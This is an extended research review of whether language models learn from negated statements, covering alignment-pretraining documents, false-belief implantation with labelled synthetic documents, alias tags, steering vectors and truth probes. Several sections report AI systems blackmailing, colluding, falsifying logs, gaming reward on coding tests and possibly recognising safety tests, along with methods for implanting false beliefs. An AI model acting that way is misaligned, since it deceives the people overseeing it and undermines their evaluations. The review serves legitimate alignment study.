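Even after the reasoning training, the copy trained on good conduct did best on the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining* and the one trained on bad conduct did worst, as expected. The gaps between the copies were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios. All three copies chose the good option more often than the 6.9-billion-weight models had.

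The order did not hold in conversation. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in replies to real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with the company's rules for its models, and willingness to blackmail someone. The copies trained on good and bad conduct scored about the same on five of the seven. The copy trained on good conduct did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad conduct did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

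On every chat test, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third copy, which had none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved. In the terms used earlier for Pangolin, this would be an effect of mention, not of what the documents claim. But the third copy was given no extra documents on another subject in their place, so the experiment cannot show whether the subject mattered.

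The three copies also did not differ significantly on average across the agentic tests, in which a model takes a series of actions instead of only replying. Some of these tests measured covert rule-breaking, and others used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on good conduct did best at not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, but worst on a task about checking long documents.

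This limits what the documents can show about negation in realistic settings. If a model is no more likely to cheat after reading about AI systems that behave badly, there is no affirmative effect to compare with the effect of a denial. The same problem arose when GPT-3 failed to answer in German as Pangolin.

A model might also score well after this kind of training because it has become better at recognising safety tests, since many of the documents describe AI systems in such tests. OpenAI did not control for this.

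### A few conflicting examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training overrides the effects of such documents. They invented a setting in which a model chooses a ship and crew for a trading run, and can either pick the cheapest or follow a charter of seven rules. Their largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, which is openly available and has about 110 billion weights.

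They trained one copy on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general training in following instructions, the model saw 8,192 examples of choosing a crew. The charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every example, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The rate fell to 13%. A similar change also reduced the rate of profitable choices in a copy trained on documents about maximising profit, from 92% to 46%.

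The model's answers to questions about the charter hardly changed, so a developer who only asked about its rules would have missed the change in its behavior. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit anyway.

### How the documents portray good conduct

*Alignment Pretraining* used a language model to write its documents and instructed it to explain what the AI did, why it did it, and "why it would not do the other alternative action". Almost every document is therefore likely to say both what the AI did and what it would not do.

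Two of the published samples say what an AI system does not do. In an imitation research paper, an AI that checks code reports a security flaw. The paper explains that hiding the flaw would be deceptive, and adds that the AI never considered letting it through to gain more autonomy for AI systems. In a textbook chapter, an agent finds a way to keep its access to a computer system after its permissions end. It reports the problem and "does not pursue any form of covert persistence or backdoor development".

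Other documents show the AI rejecting a bad option. In a passage from a science fiction thriller, an AI that has escaped human control simulates ways to dominate its creators, then abandons the idea. OpenAI printed samples from the same collection, including the outline of a film in which an AI faces "a choice between deception and truth" and picks the truth.

In some scenarios the good action is a refusal. For example, one lecture transcript is about an AI that declines computing power from a foreign government. In such cases, what the AI does cannot be clearly separated from what it does not do.

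The documents about bad conduct follow the same instructions with the two actions swapped, so they say that an AI does the bad action and would not do the good one. For example, an AI hides the security flaw, and the text explains why the AI would not report it.

Both sets of documents mention the good and the bad action, so they should have had similar effects if the models had learned only that AI systems and certain actions appear together. Instead, the rate went to 0.9% after one set and 73.5% after the other. The models must have learned something about which action the AI takes. Word counts could still play a part, since a document probably says more about the action its AI chooses.

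### Separating good conduct from denied bad conduct

Misalignment could have fallen even if the models did not use the denials. A model that learns only that AI systems report security flaws will choose "report the flaw" in the test, so it will never choose "hide the flaw", even if it has learned nothing from "the AI would not hide it". Meinke and Evans also mixed assertions with denials, which left the same uncertainty about whether the denials had an effect.

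Success on the textbook scenarios does not show whether a model acts on statements about what an AI does not do. In the scenarios printed in the paper, the good option often involves telling the developers about something or leaving a decision to people. A model could have learned to expect this behavior from the passages about what an AI does, and applied it to new scenarios on that basis alone.

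To separate the two, researchers would have to split the documents into sets such as these.

| Document set | Example |
|---|---|
| Good action only | "The AI reported the flaw" |
| Denial only | "The AI did not hide the flaw" |
| Both | "The AI reported the flaw and did not hide it" |
| Outcome left open | "The AI could report the flaw or hide it" |

The sets should match in length and cover the same scenarios. The last set, like the neutral documents about Pangolin, measures the effect of mentioning the two actions.

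The test also needs more than two options. If the model can only hide the flaw or report it, both kinds of document predict the same answer, as with the sunny and rainy months in the weather reports. The test could instead let the model report the flaw, repair it without telling anyone, ask another system to check it, or hide it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model chooses each of these four options 25% of the time before training. If documents about the good action raise reporting to 85% and the other three options share the rest equally, hiding falls to 5%. If the documents instead say that an AI system does not hide flaws, a model that follows them perfectly would never hide the flaw, but might choose each of the other three options a third of the time. Hiding becomes much rarer in both cases, so researchers can tell what the model has learned only from the rates of the other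 three options.

This experiment would not require pretraining a model from scratch, because a billion tokens at the end of training had a large effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. The paper's instructions for writing documents are public, and researchers could start on the first set by removing the clause about the alternative action. They would still have to check the documents, since a language model writing about a difficult choice may well mention the rejected option without being asked.

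### Ablations that come close

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. No published ablation tests statements of what an AI system does separately from statements of what it does not do, but several change how documents or conversations present good conduct.

Tice and colleagues tried replacing their documents with fiction about admirable AI characters, including old novels with an AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment much less than the original documents did. The researchers think this could be because the stories were about different situations, or because much of their text was plot and scenery. The result therefore doesn't show that a model has to read about an AI rejecting a specific bad option.

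Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has a chance to misbehave and does not take it. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The assistant avoids the bad action in both sets of transcripts, so the model learned fairly little from the avoidance alone. A bare denial such as "Claude does not blackmail people" also leaves out the reasons for avoiding the action. The comparison is only suggestive, because the transcripts demonstrate behavior rather than describe it, and they include what the assistant does instead of misbehaving, which a bare denial does not.

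Baines and colleagues compared demonstrations with descriptions directly. All of their examples of choosing a crew now followed the charter, but two of its seven rules never came up in them, so the model could learn those two only from the earlier documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules 53% of the time when trained on documents that included worked cases, and 19% of the time when trained without documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%.

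The researchers then replaced the worked cases for those two rules with the same amount of text describing, in general terms, dispatchers who follow them. They report that the benefit shrank "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share of the benefit that was lost or the share that remained.

The substitute text still described dispatchers doing the right thing. Documents that say only that a dispatcher does not make the wrong choice would contain no worked cases and would usually give the model less information about what to do instead. The weaker effect of general descriptions is therefore a reason to expect little from such documents.

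## Definitions with "is not" and documents labelled false

Documents about well-behaved AI systems usually say both what an AI does and what it does not do, which makes it hard to tell what effect the denials have. Researchers have also studied the question by keeping an affirmative statement the same and changing only the word or label that marks it as true or false, both in one-line definitions and in whole documents.

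### Aliases and random tags

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns during training which statements it can rely on. They took 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as what the person did and which region they lived in. They replaced every name with an alias, a meaningless string such as "xyz". Some training items were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" followed by "Queen". Others were definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means xyz is an alias for Cleopatra.

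The first string in the definition, here "qwerty", is a tag. The researchers used two random strings as tags, so the model could not know from pretraining what either one meant. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers about the same alias, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. The unreliable tag was in effect a false label whose meaning the model had to learn for itself.

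The table follows four aliases through the two stages of training.

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Stage 2, answers | None | None |

In the first stage, the researchers trained Pythia, an openly available base model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions and answers together. A careful reader would notice that Socrates never lived in the UK and, after many such cases, conclude that the second tag marks false definitions. The second stage contained only definitions, about new people and new aliases. The researchers then asked questions such as "What did qwe do?" A model that had accepted the definition of qwe would answer "Scientist", but in the paper's illustration the trained model answers "King".

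The second stage does not penalise a model for accepting a definition with the unreliable tag. If the model still treats the two tags differently there, it must be applying something it learned in the first stage to statements it has never seen.

### False definitions still had an effect

In the first stage, the model was trained on answers to five of the six questions about each alias, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing. They compared its accuracy on aliases that had definitions with its accuracy on aliases that had answers but no definition. Reliable definitions improved accuracy, while unreliable ones lowered it slightly because the model still partly relied on them. It partly treated abc as Socrates, even though every answer about abc in the training data contradicted this and it went through the data 20 times.

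Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the likely reason is that abc and Socrates appeared next to each other. In the terms used for Pangolin, the model weakly enacted the false definitions as affirmed. It also never named the person whom the answers actually described when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias like abc.

After the second stage, the model used definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 training runs. The training loss did not show this difference, because the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Cook and colleagues described this gap between learning to produce an instruction and learning to follow it.

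The gap between the tags was larger when the question was simply "What is the name of qwe?" In the second stage, the researchers also gave some definitions a third tag, which the model had not seen before. The model answered the name question better for those aliases than for aliases with the reliable tag. The researchers cannot explain this result. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag in the first stage, it should have done worse with an unknown tag. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

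The tags still affected the model in another version, where each tag had its usual meaning for only 95% of the people. The model relied more on false definitions with the mostly reliable tag than on true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, so the tag had more effect than the answers the model had seen about those same aliases. When the tags were right only half the time, and so carried no information, the model treated them the same.

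This bears on ordinary negation because "not" and "never" also mark how the rest of a sentence should be used, and they appear in a huge number of pretraining texts. If a 2.8-billion-weight model can learn what a random string implies from a few thousand examples, a larger one could plausibly have learned what "never" implies. The effect does seem to depend on model size, since it first became noticeable in a Pythia model with one billion weights and grew in larger ones. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B.

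The tag worked only when the alias came before the name. It could then stand at the start of the definition or between the alias and the name, where "is not" stands in "abc is not Socrates". When the name came first, the model did badly on the name question with or without the tag. Most sentences about Pangolin put the chatbot first and the behaviour last, which matches the order in which the tag worked.

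When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt next to the question, the model learned to rely on those with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one. But it only partly used the tags when storing definitions for later.

### Using "is" and "is not" as tags

One interpretation of the main result is that the model learned to treat the random tags as if they meant "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful but do not consider it an explanation, because nothing in the training required the model to apply these meanings to new definitions. In a footnote, they describe a direct test in which they skipped the first stage and trained a model only on the second-stage definitions, replacing the random tags with the words "is" and "is not".

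The model used the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions on questions about identity, such as the name behind an alias. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, the "is" definitions had no advantage.

The first result shows that the negation made some difference, because a model that had learned only which strings occur together would have named Curie equally often after "qwe is Curie" and "qwe is not Curie". But the footnote gives no rates and no comparison with aliases that had no definition. By the definitions used for Pangolin, the model ignored the negated sentence if "is not" left it no more likely to say "Curie" than before. If "is not" made the name more likely, but by less than "is" did, the model enacted the sentence as affirmed. Either may have happened.

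The result on attributes is harder to interpret. Someone who reads that qwe is not Curie learns almost nothing about where qwe lived. If qwe could be any of the 4,000 people with equal probability, "qwe is Curie" provides about 12 bits of information and "qwe is not Curie" about 0.0004. A model that understood both sentences would do much better on attributes after "is". The model did not, and there are two main possible explanations. It may have used neither definition when it answered, so that both groups of aliases stayed near the baseline. Or it may have used both in the same way, and placed qwe in Curie's country after either sentence.

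The first possibility seems somewhat more likely, because the test left out the first stage, whose answers could have taught the model that definitions matter for such questions. Berglund and colleagues also found that models recall information more easily than they act on it. Comparing these results with results for undefined aliases would settle the question.

The wording may also have been odd. The footnote does not give the position of "is not" within the definition. If it took the tag's usual place, the definitions contained strings like "is not qwe Curie", which is ungrammatical.

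For Pangolin, the question about identity resembles asking the model what it has read, and the question about attributes is closer to asking it to behave accordingly. The footnote suggests that a model could register "never" in the first kind of test but not show it in the second. However, the footnote describes a single small experiment, and its negated sentences ruled out only one person among thousands. By contrast, "Pangolin never answers in German" would be far more informative if the chatbot otherwise spoke German half the time.

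### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund and colleagues studied source reliability with chatbots instead of aliases. They invented 60 chatbots and had two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unattributed description that matched one outlet's version. These descriptions were the only evidence about which outlet to believe. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

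The model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when the unattributed statements always matched TechNews, 100% of the time when 90% of them did, and 92% of the time when 75% did. It therefore favoured the more reliable outlet rather than reproducing the proportion in which each outlet had been right. When both outlets were equally reliable, it gave the TechNews version 60% of the time, close to the expected even split.

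This effect looks much stronger than the one with aliases, but the model could have succeeded by recalling TechNews, which supplied another description of every chatbot that BusinessNews got wrong. It never had to treat a BusinessNews statement as false without having a replacement. In the experiment with aliases, the unreliable definition was the only one available, and the model partly accepted it. "Pangolin answers in English, never in German" differs from the bare denial in the same way, because it supplies a replacement.

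The test also measured only recall. Berglund and colleagues tried some versions in which the model had to act on the more reliable description, but they call those early results inconclusive.

In both experiments the training data showed which source was right. Models also seem to favor some sources without such training when the prompt contains conflicting texts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 openly available models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. Simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. A set of training documents repeats its claim thousands of times, so a source's low credibility might have little effect there.

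The results of Slocum and colleagues fit this, since changing which institutions their synthetic documents cited made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted claim on some tests, but that revision changed much more of the text than changing the institutions did. The chatbot and alias experiments gave the model evidence that one kind of source was usually wrong, and none of these documents did.

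### Warnings at the top of a document

A doubtful source is only a hint that a claim may be false. Slocum and colleagues also tested an explicit warning, which they added to the top of every synthetic document in a set before training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the set as usual.

The first warning was a general statement that the document was synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The second also included a summary of the invented world and identified which parts were untrue. In a related comparison, the researchers varied how noticeable the warning was, and one version labelled the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

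The results depended on how plausible the claim was. The researchers sorted their claims into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- invented versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
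- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims. They had little or no effect on its belief in the other three groups of claims, however prominent the warnings were. The researchers found the same when they trained on conversations instead of documents and put the warning at the start of the user's question or the assistant's answer.

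When the researchers showed the model a document with a disclaimer and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified the disclaimer and classed the content as false. Even without a warning, the untrained model rated most of the documents as obviously machine-written, often nearly as strongly as it did labelled ones. It still learned their claims in training. As with the tags, the model's ability to identify a marker in a prompt did not mean that it used the marker during training.

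A more general warning was no more effective. The researchers first trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how developers implant false beliefs with synthetic documents, then trained it on the synthetic documents. This did not reduce the model's belief in the claims. Putting the blog post in the prompt of models already trained on those documents did not reduce their belief either.

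However, the warnings may also have weakened learning of the plausible claims without the test showing it. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, while belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, and belief in the egregious ones gained more from additional documents. If a warning made each document only a quarter as persuasive, 40,000 documents would work like 10,000, which is still enough for a plausible claim but may be too few for an egregious one. The warning would then appear to affect only egregious claims, even though it had weakened the learning of all of them. Repeating the test with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would show whether this happened.

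Even on that reading, labelling documents as false gives little protection when the training set is large. The label might matter more with only a few hundred labelled sentences about a chatbot.

### How a label differs from a negated sentence

A document labelled false differs in several ways from a sentence like "Pangolin never answers in German", so a model that overlooks the label may not overlook "never". The most obvious difference is how much of the text asserts the claim. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, and the general warning adds roughly 20. After the warning, each document repeats the false claim and gives reasons for it. About 96% of the training loss therefore comes from text written as though the claim were true, unless the warning makes that text much easier to predict.

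In a set of bare denials, every sentence that states the claim also negates it, so the model never trains on a passage affirming that Pangolin answers in German. It still learns to predict "German" in sentences about Pangolin, but the reasons, examples and consequences that fill a document labelled false are either missing or support the denial.

Documents written to support a denial also differ from documents with a warning at the top. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the documents saying that Claude never games its reward explained what Claude does instead. A labelled version of the opposite set would have described at length how Claude games its reward, with a warning not to believe it. The weak effect of warnings is therefore relevant mainly to labelled documents and is little evidence about documents written to support a denial.

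Prior knowledge is another difference, because the warnings clearly helped only where the model already had strong grounds for rejecting the claim. A model knows a lot about gravity, but nothing about an invented chatbot or events after its training data ends. "The following statement is false: Pangolin answers in German" would therefore resemble the cases in which the warning had little or no effect. Writing documents that affirm a behaviour and labelling them false is unlikely to teach a model that a new product lacks that behaviour.

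The tests also measured whether models believed claims about the world, not how they behaved. A model could believe a claim about Pangolin despite a label calling it false, without that belief affecting its replies.

### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did stop models from absorbing the false claims by training them on conversations whose system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the invented world and labelled it false. The prompt also included an instruction to "pretend as if these facts are true", and the assistant's replies in the training data went along with the false claim. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer showed belief in the claim, even for claims in the more plausible groups.

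The method's effect depended on the format. When the same kind of instruction was at the top of a document instead of a conversation, the method prevented belief in the egregious claims but was not fully effective for the others. The document version still substantially lowered belief on a test where the model reads full accounts of the true and invented worlds and decides which is more likely.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary, truthful way of answering. They had also found that an untrained model gives the false answers to direct questions when a prompt tells it to pretend. A simpler explanation, then, may be that the instruction already accounts for much of the content of the training replies, so training does less to store the claim in the model's weights. The two explanations are compatible, and both depend on the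 model connecting the false claim with the instruction.

The word "pretend" gives a reason why the following pages assert a false claim, whereas a plain "this is false" only marks the claim as wrong.

Later work shows that a marker can confine what a model learns, but that this depends on the learning rate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model on thousands of documents, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant false fact. The aim was for the model to believe a fact only when the tag was present. Belief with the tag was the same at all three learning rates tested. At the lowest rate, belief without the tag stayed where it had been before training, but at both higher rates the model believed the false facts even without the tag.

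The same researchers added some documents with true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a signal that the text after it was false. They evidently thought a model might learn this, as Pythia had with the random strings. Someone who wants a false label to work could instead try to teach the model such a signal, by training it first on many labelled statements that other training text contradicts, and only then on the labelled statements of interest. The alias experiment did this and obtained a small but measurable effect.

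A marker with no stated meaning is not enough to stop a model from believing a document. Slocum and colleagues put one on all their synthetic documents, and it mainly affected how often the model raised the implanted claim unprompted. It did little to weaken the model's belief in the claim. Similarly, a model trained on marked documents about Pangolin might stop volunteering that Pangolin answers in German but still answer in German when addressed as Pangolin.

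### Reward-hacking documents with false labels

The claims in those experiments were about cakes, concrete and gravity. In an informal experiment from August 2026, the documents labelled false were about AI systems gaming their reward. The experiment took a few days, and its author describes the results as preliminary.

The author started with a published set of synthetic documents that describe particular ways of cheating on coding tasks, and had a small language model add warnings to the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was false. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model from Alibaba, trained on only the plain documents, and another trained on only the labelled ones.

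Both copies then mentioned the described methods significantly more often than the untrained model when asked general questions about reward hacking, so the labels had not prevented them from learning about the methods. This is weaker evidence about negation than it may seem, because the test was a keyword search, which would also have counted a reply that rejected a method. A model can also learn a method from a description labelled false, just as a person can learn a card trick from an account headed "this never happened".

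The author also scored the models for misalignment, averaging their scores on six tests that ranged from open-ended questions about the model's goals to scenarios in which it could frame a colleague. The author trained on each set of documents twice, with different random seeds. The scores below are from before any reinforcement learning.

| Training | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 0.062 | 0.142 |
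| Documents labelled false | 0.147 | 0.073 |

The untrained model scored 0.023, so all four trained models were somewhat more misaligned. The labelled documents seem to have done more harm than the plain ones with the first seed, and less with the second. The averages are 0.110 for the labelled documents and 0.102 for the plain ones, a difference of less than 0.01, while the two runs in each row differ by more than 0.07. Two seeds are far too few to tell whether the labels reduced misalignment, increased it or had no effect.

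The models then went through reinforcement learning on 93 coding problems with faulty tests. Models trained on either set cheated more than those trained on neither, again with large differences between runs, but they settled on a simpler way of cheating that the documents had not described. At most, this suggests that reading about some forms of cheating made another form more likely. It does not show models carrying out the specific behaviour that the labelled documents attribute to AI systems.

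It is uncertain whether the documents' content caused the increase in cheating. The models without document training spent most of their reinforcement learning on getting the answer format right and keeping their reasoning short, while the document-trained models followed these rules more readily from the start. They may have cheated more partly because they had more steps left in which to discover that cheating earned reward. A group trained beforehand on documents about an unrelated subject would have shown how much of the increase depended on the documents being about reward hacking.

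## Why a denial might be followed, lost or reversed

A model can lower its loss on "Pangolin never answers in German" just by getting better at predicting those words. The proposed explanations differ on what else this training changes. Some imply that the model will follow the denial, and others that it will lose the word "never" or become more likely to answer in German. Several could be true together, because they describe different parts of the same process.

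### Association between name and behaviour

The simplest explanation is that training associates Pangolin with German regardless of the words between them. If so, training on denials should make German more common, by as much as training on neutral documents that mention both words. The priming that Sun and colleagues measured fits this explanation. So does the partial acceptance of false definitions in the alias experiment, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed to "association by proximity".

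However, the model has already read "never" by the time it predicts "German". Training can therefore make "German" more likely after "never answers in" without changing Pangolin's replies, in which case the model would ignore the denial. Association also can't explain the opposite effects of the two sets of documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

### A general shift in the model's internal state

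A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer reads. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v that researchers add to the activations h to change what the model does:

h′ = h + v

According to Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuning may often do little more than this. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier studies. In one, the model learned to always choose either the safer or the riskier of two options, and then had to say which tendency it had. In another, it learned distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and then had to name the city.

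The researchers trained a small set of added weights in a single layer and compared how these changed the activations at different tokens. For nearly every pair of tokens, the changes lay along almost the same line, even when one token came from a training example and the other from an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. Steering vectors that they trained directly matched or outperformed the fine-tuned weights on every task except one, which both methods failed. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that a single vector reproduced the behaviour of its fine-tuned models.

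In the model trained to choose safely, the words closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet", which has no obvious link to caution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general concept of caution, and that training found a vector pointing towards it. In the task with the unnamed city, they added the vector only at the city's codename. Training on Pangolin could work in the same way and leave other chatbots unaffected.

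It is unclear what such a vector would encode for a denial. It may encode the topic, which denials and affirmations share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found vectors of this kind in models fine-tuned on synthetic documents. They measured how fine-tuning changed each model's activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web pages, then added the average change to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked a model trained on false baking facts for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking a cake.

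Minder and colleagues think the model learns this vector because every training document is about the same thing, so a constant push towards that topic makes them all easier to predict. When they cancelled the push, the loss on the training documents rose. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two of the three models, which suggests the push is a form of overfitting. Documents denying that Pangolin speaks German are just as uniform in topic, so the same reasoning predicts a push towards German.

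The vector could instead encode a positive concept that fits the denial. "Never takes risks" is close to "cautious", and "never reward hacks" might become "honest". "Never answers in German" has no such counterpart unless the model learns "answers in English". If this is right, models should follow a denial more readily when the opposite of the denied behavior is a familiar trait.

A vector could also point away from German, even though the training sentence ends in "German" and a push away from the word there would raise the loss. This is possible because the effect of a constant vector can depend on the rest of the text. For one task, Wang and colleagues trained a model to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding the same vector whether or not the trigger was present produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new prompts of the same type, apparently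 by changing how much the model drew on the trigger. A single vector might therefore make "German" more likely after "never answers in" and less likely at the start of a reply.

The evidence for constant vectors has gaps. Wang and colleagues used one model and trained it on examples, not on descriptions or denials. On the tasks with codenames, fine-tuning every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, so the explanation covers a set-up in which training a single layer worked better. The vectors are also hard to interpret. For the codename tasks, the learned vectors barely resembled the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the codename, and retraining with another random seed gave a different vector.

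Models can also keep a false belief after losing most of the topic vector. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 pages greatly weakened the traces of the topic, and with 40,000 an AI agent could no longer reliably identify the documents' topic. Llama 3.2 1B also lost some of its belief in the false facts, but Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost considerably less. Slocum and colleagues' standard procedure used equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so a constant bias towards the topic probably explains little of what their models learned.

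### How models represent a negated statement

A model that doesn't combine "not" with the rest of a sentence could hardly learn a denial from it. Researchers study this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. In its usual form it computes

p(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the researchers fit on labelled statements, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a "truth direction": the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe is to call the statement true.

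Laubrock measures how well a probe or a model's own answers separate true statements from false ones with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = √2 · z(A)

Here A is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and z converts this chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives an A of 50% and a d′ of 0. A negative d′ means false statements usually score higher. With the 748 pairs of statements in this test, the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

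Laubrock trained probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table shows the results for two base models before and after supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations. It also shows how well the models' own answers separated true negated statements from false ones.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, fine-tuned | Answers, base | Answers, fine-tuned |
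|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | +0.69 | +0.80 | +3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | +3.05 | −0.88 | +4.54 |

At a d′ of −1.28, a true negated statement scored higher than a false one only about 18% of the time, and at −1.43 only about 16%. In these base models, the truth direction apparently reflected whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not", so "Bokaro is not in China" got a low truth score because Bokaro is not a Chinese city.

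The base models still encoded the negation in some form, since probes that Laubrock trained directly on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly. He did not test whether the models' answers followed the faulty direction on individual statements. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models did not have this fault and judged the negated statements perfectly before any post-training.

A denial might be lost or reversed partly because the model processes the negation late. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost all negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but worked on both from the middle layers onwards. In statements that place a city in a country, the model seems to match the two early and apply "not" later. If fine-tuning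 on denials mostly changed how the early layers respond to Pangolin, it might strengthen the association between Pangolin and German before the negation had any effect. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training only the early layers of one copy of a model and only the later layers of another.

A probe's failure can also reflect a weakness in the probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes generalized better when trained on statements together with their opposites, apparently because they then relied less on features unrelated to truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The differences between Laubrock's models fit that proposal.

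The prediction for Pangolin is that models which combine "never" with the rest of a sentence will follow the denial, and that models which don't will ignore it or move towards German. Larger models should then follow the denial more often, because Vrabcová and colleagues found that they generally handle negated sentences in a prompt better.

The main objection is that judging a negated sentence is a different task from learning from one, because the word "never" is no longer in the context window when the model replies as Pangolin. A model may need to represent a negation correctly to learn from it, but that isn't enough. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, recognised disclaimers in a prompt but made little use of them in training.

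To find the source of the repair, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned version of each model into its base version, at chosen layers and parts of the prompt. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the improvement. A similar share transferred when the question came after the statement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes a negated statement whether or not it expects a question. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the activations for the text after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

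An ordinary training document has no question and no place for an answer. The change in OLMo 2 could therefore help the model learn from later documents containing "never", while the change in Apertus might only help that model pass a true-or-false test. OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data included 2,685 requests to judge whether statements are true, so practice at judging may have caused the repair. That practice would not necessarily teach a model to act on denials in its training data.

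Another of Laubrock's experiments suggests that a little training can teach a model to use information it already represents. After training on 1,994 correctly labelled examples, OLMo 2 could tell AI-written news from human-written news almost perfectly (a d′ of 4.28, against 0.13 after training with random labels). But the same training made its judgements of short chat messages worse than chance (a d′ of −0.58). A developer could similarly train a model on denials about many chatbots, together with conversations in which those chatbots behave as described, but the effect might not carry over to other kinds of denial.

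### Gradient alignment

In training, the gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A step that makes one text more likely also changes the probability of other texts. Let L_den be the loss on "Pangolin never answers in German" and L_ger the loss on a German reply when a user addresses the model as Pangolin. With plain gradient descent, one small step of size η on the denial changes the loss on the German reply by about

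ΔL_ger ≈ −η (∇L_den · ∇L_ger)

where ∇ marks a gradient. If the product in brackets is positive, the two gradients are aligned, and learning the denial makes the German reply more likely. If it is zero, the denial has no effect on the reply, and if it is negative, the reply becomes less likely. These cases match the three outcomes of acting on a description as affirmed, ignoring it and acting on it as a denial.

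Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed gradient alignment to explain why their model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. They suggested that the first stage of training moved the weights to a point where the gradients of these definitions line up with those of the matching answers. To test this, they computed gradients for definitions and answers that the model had never seen, using a model that had been through only the first stage. As they expected, definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with their answers.

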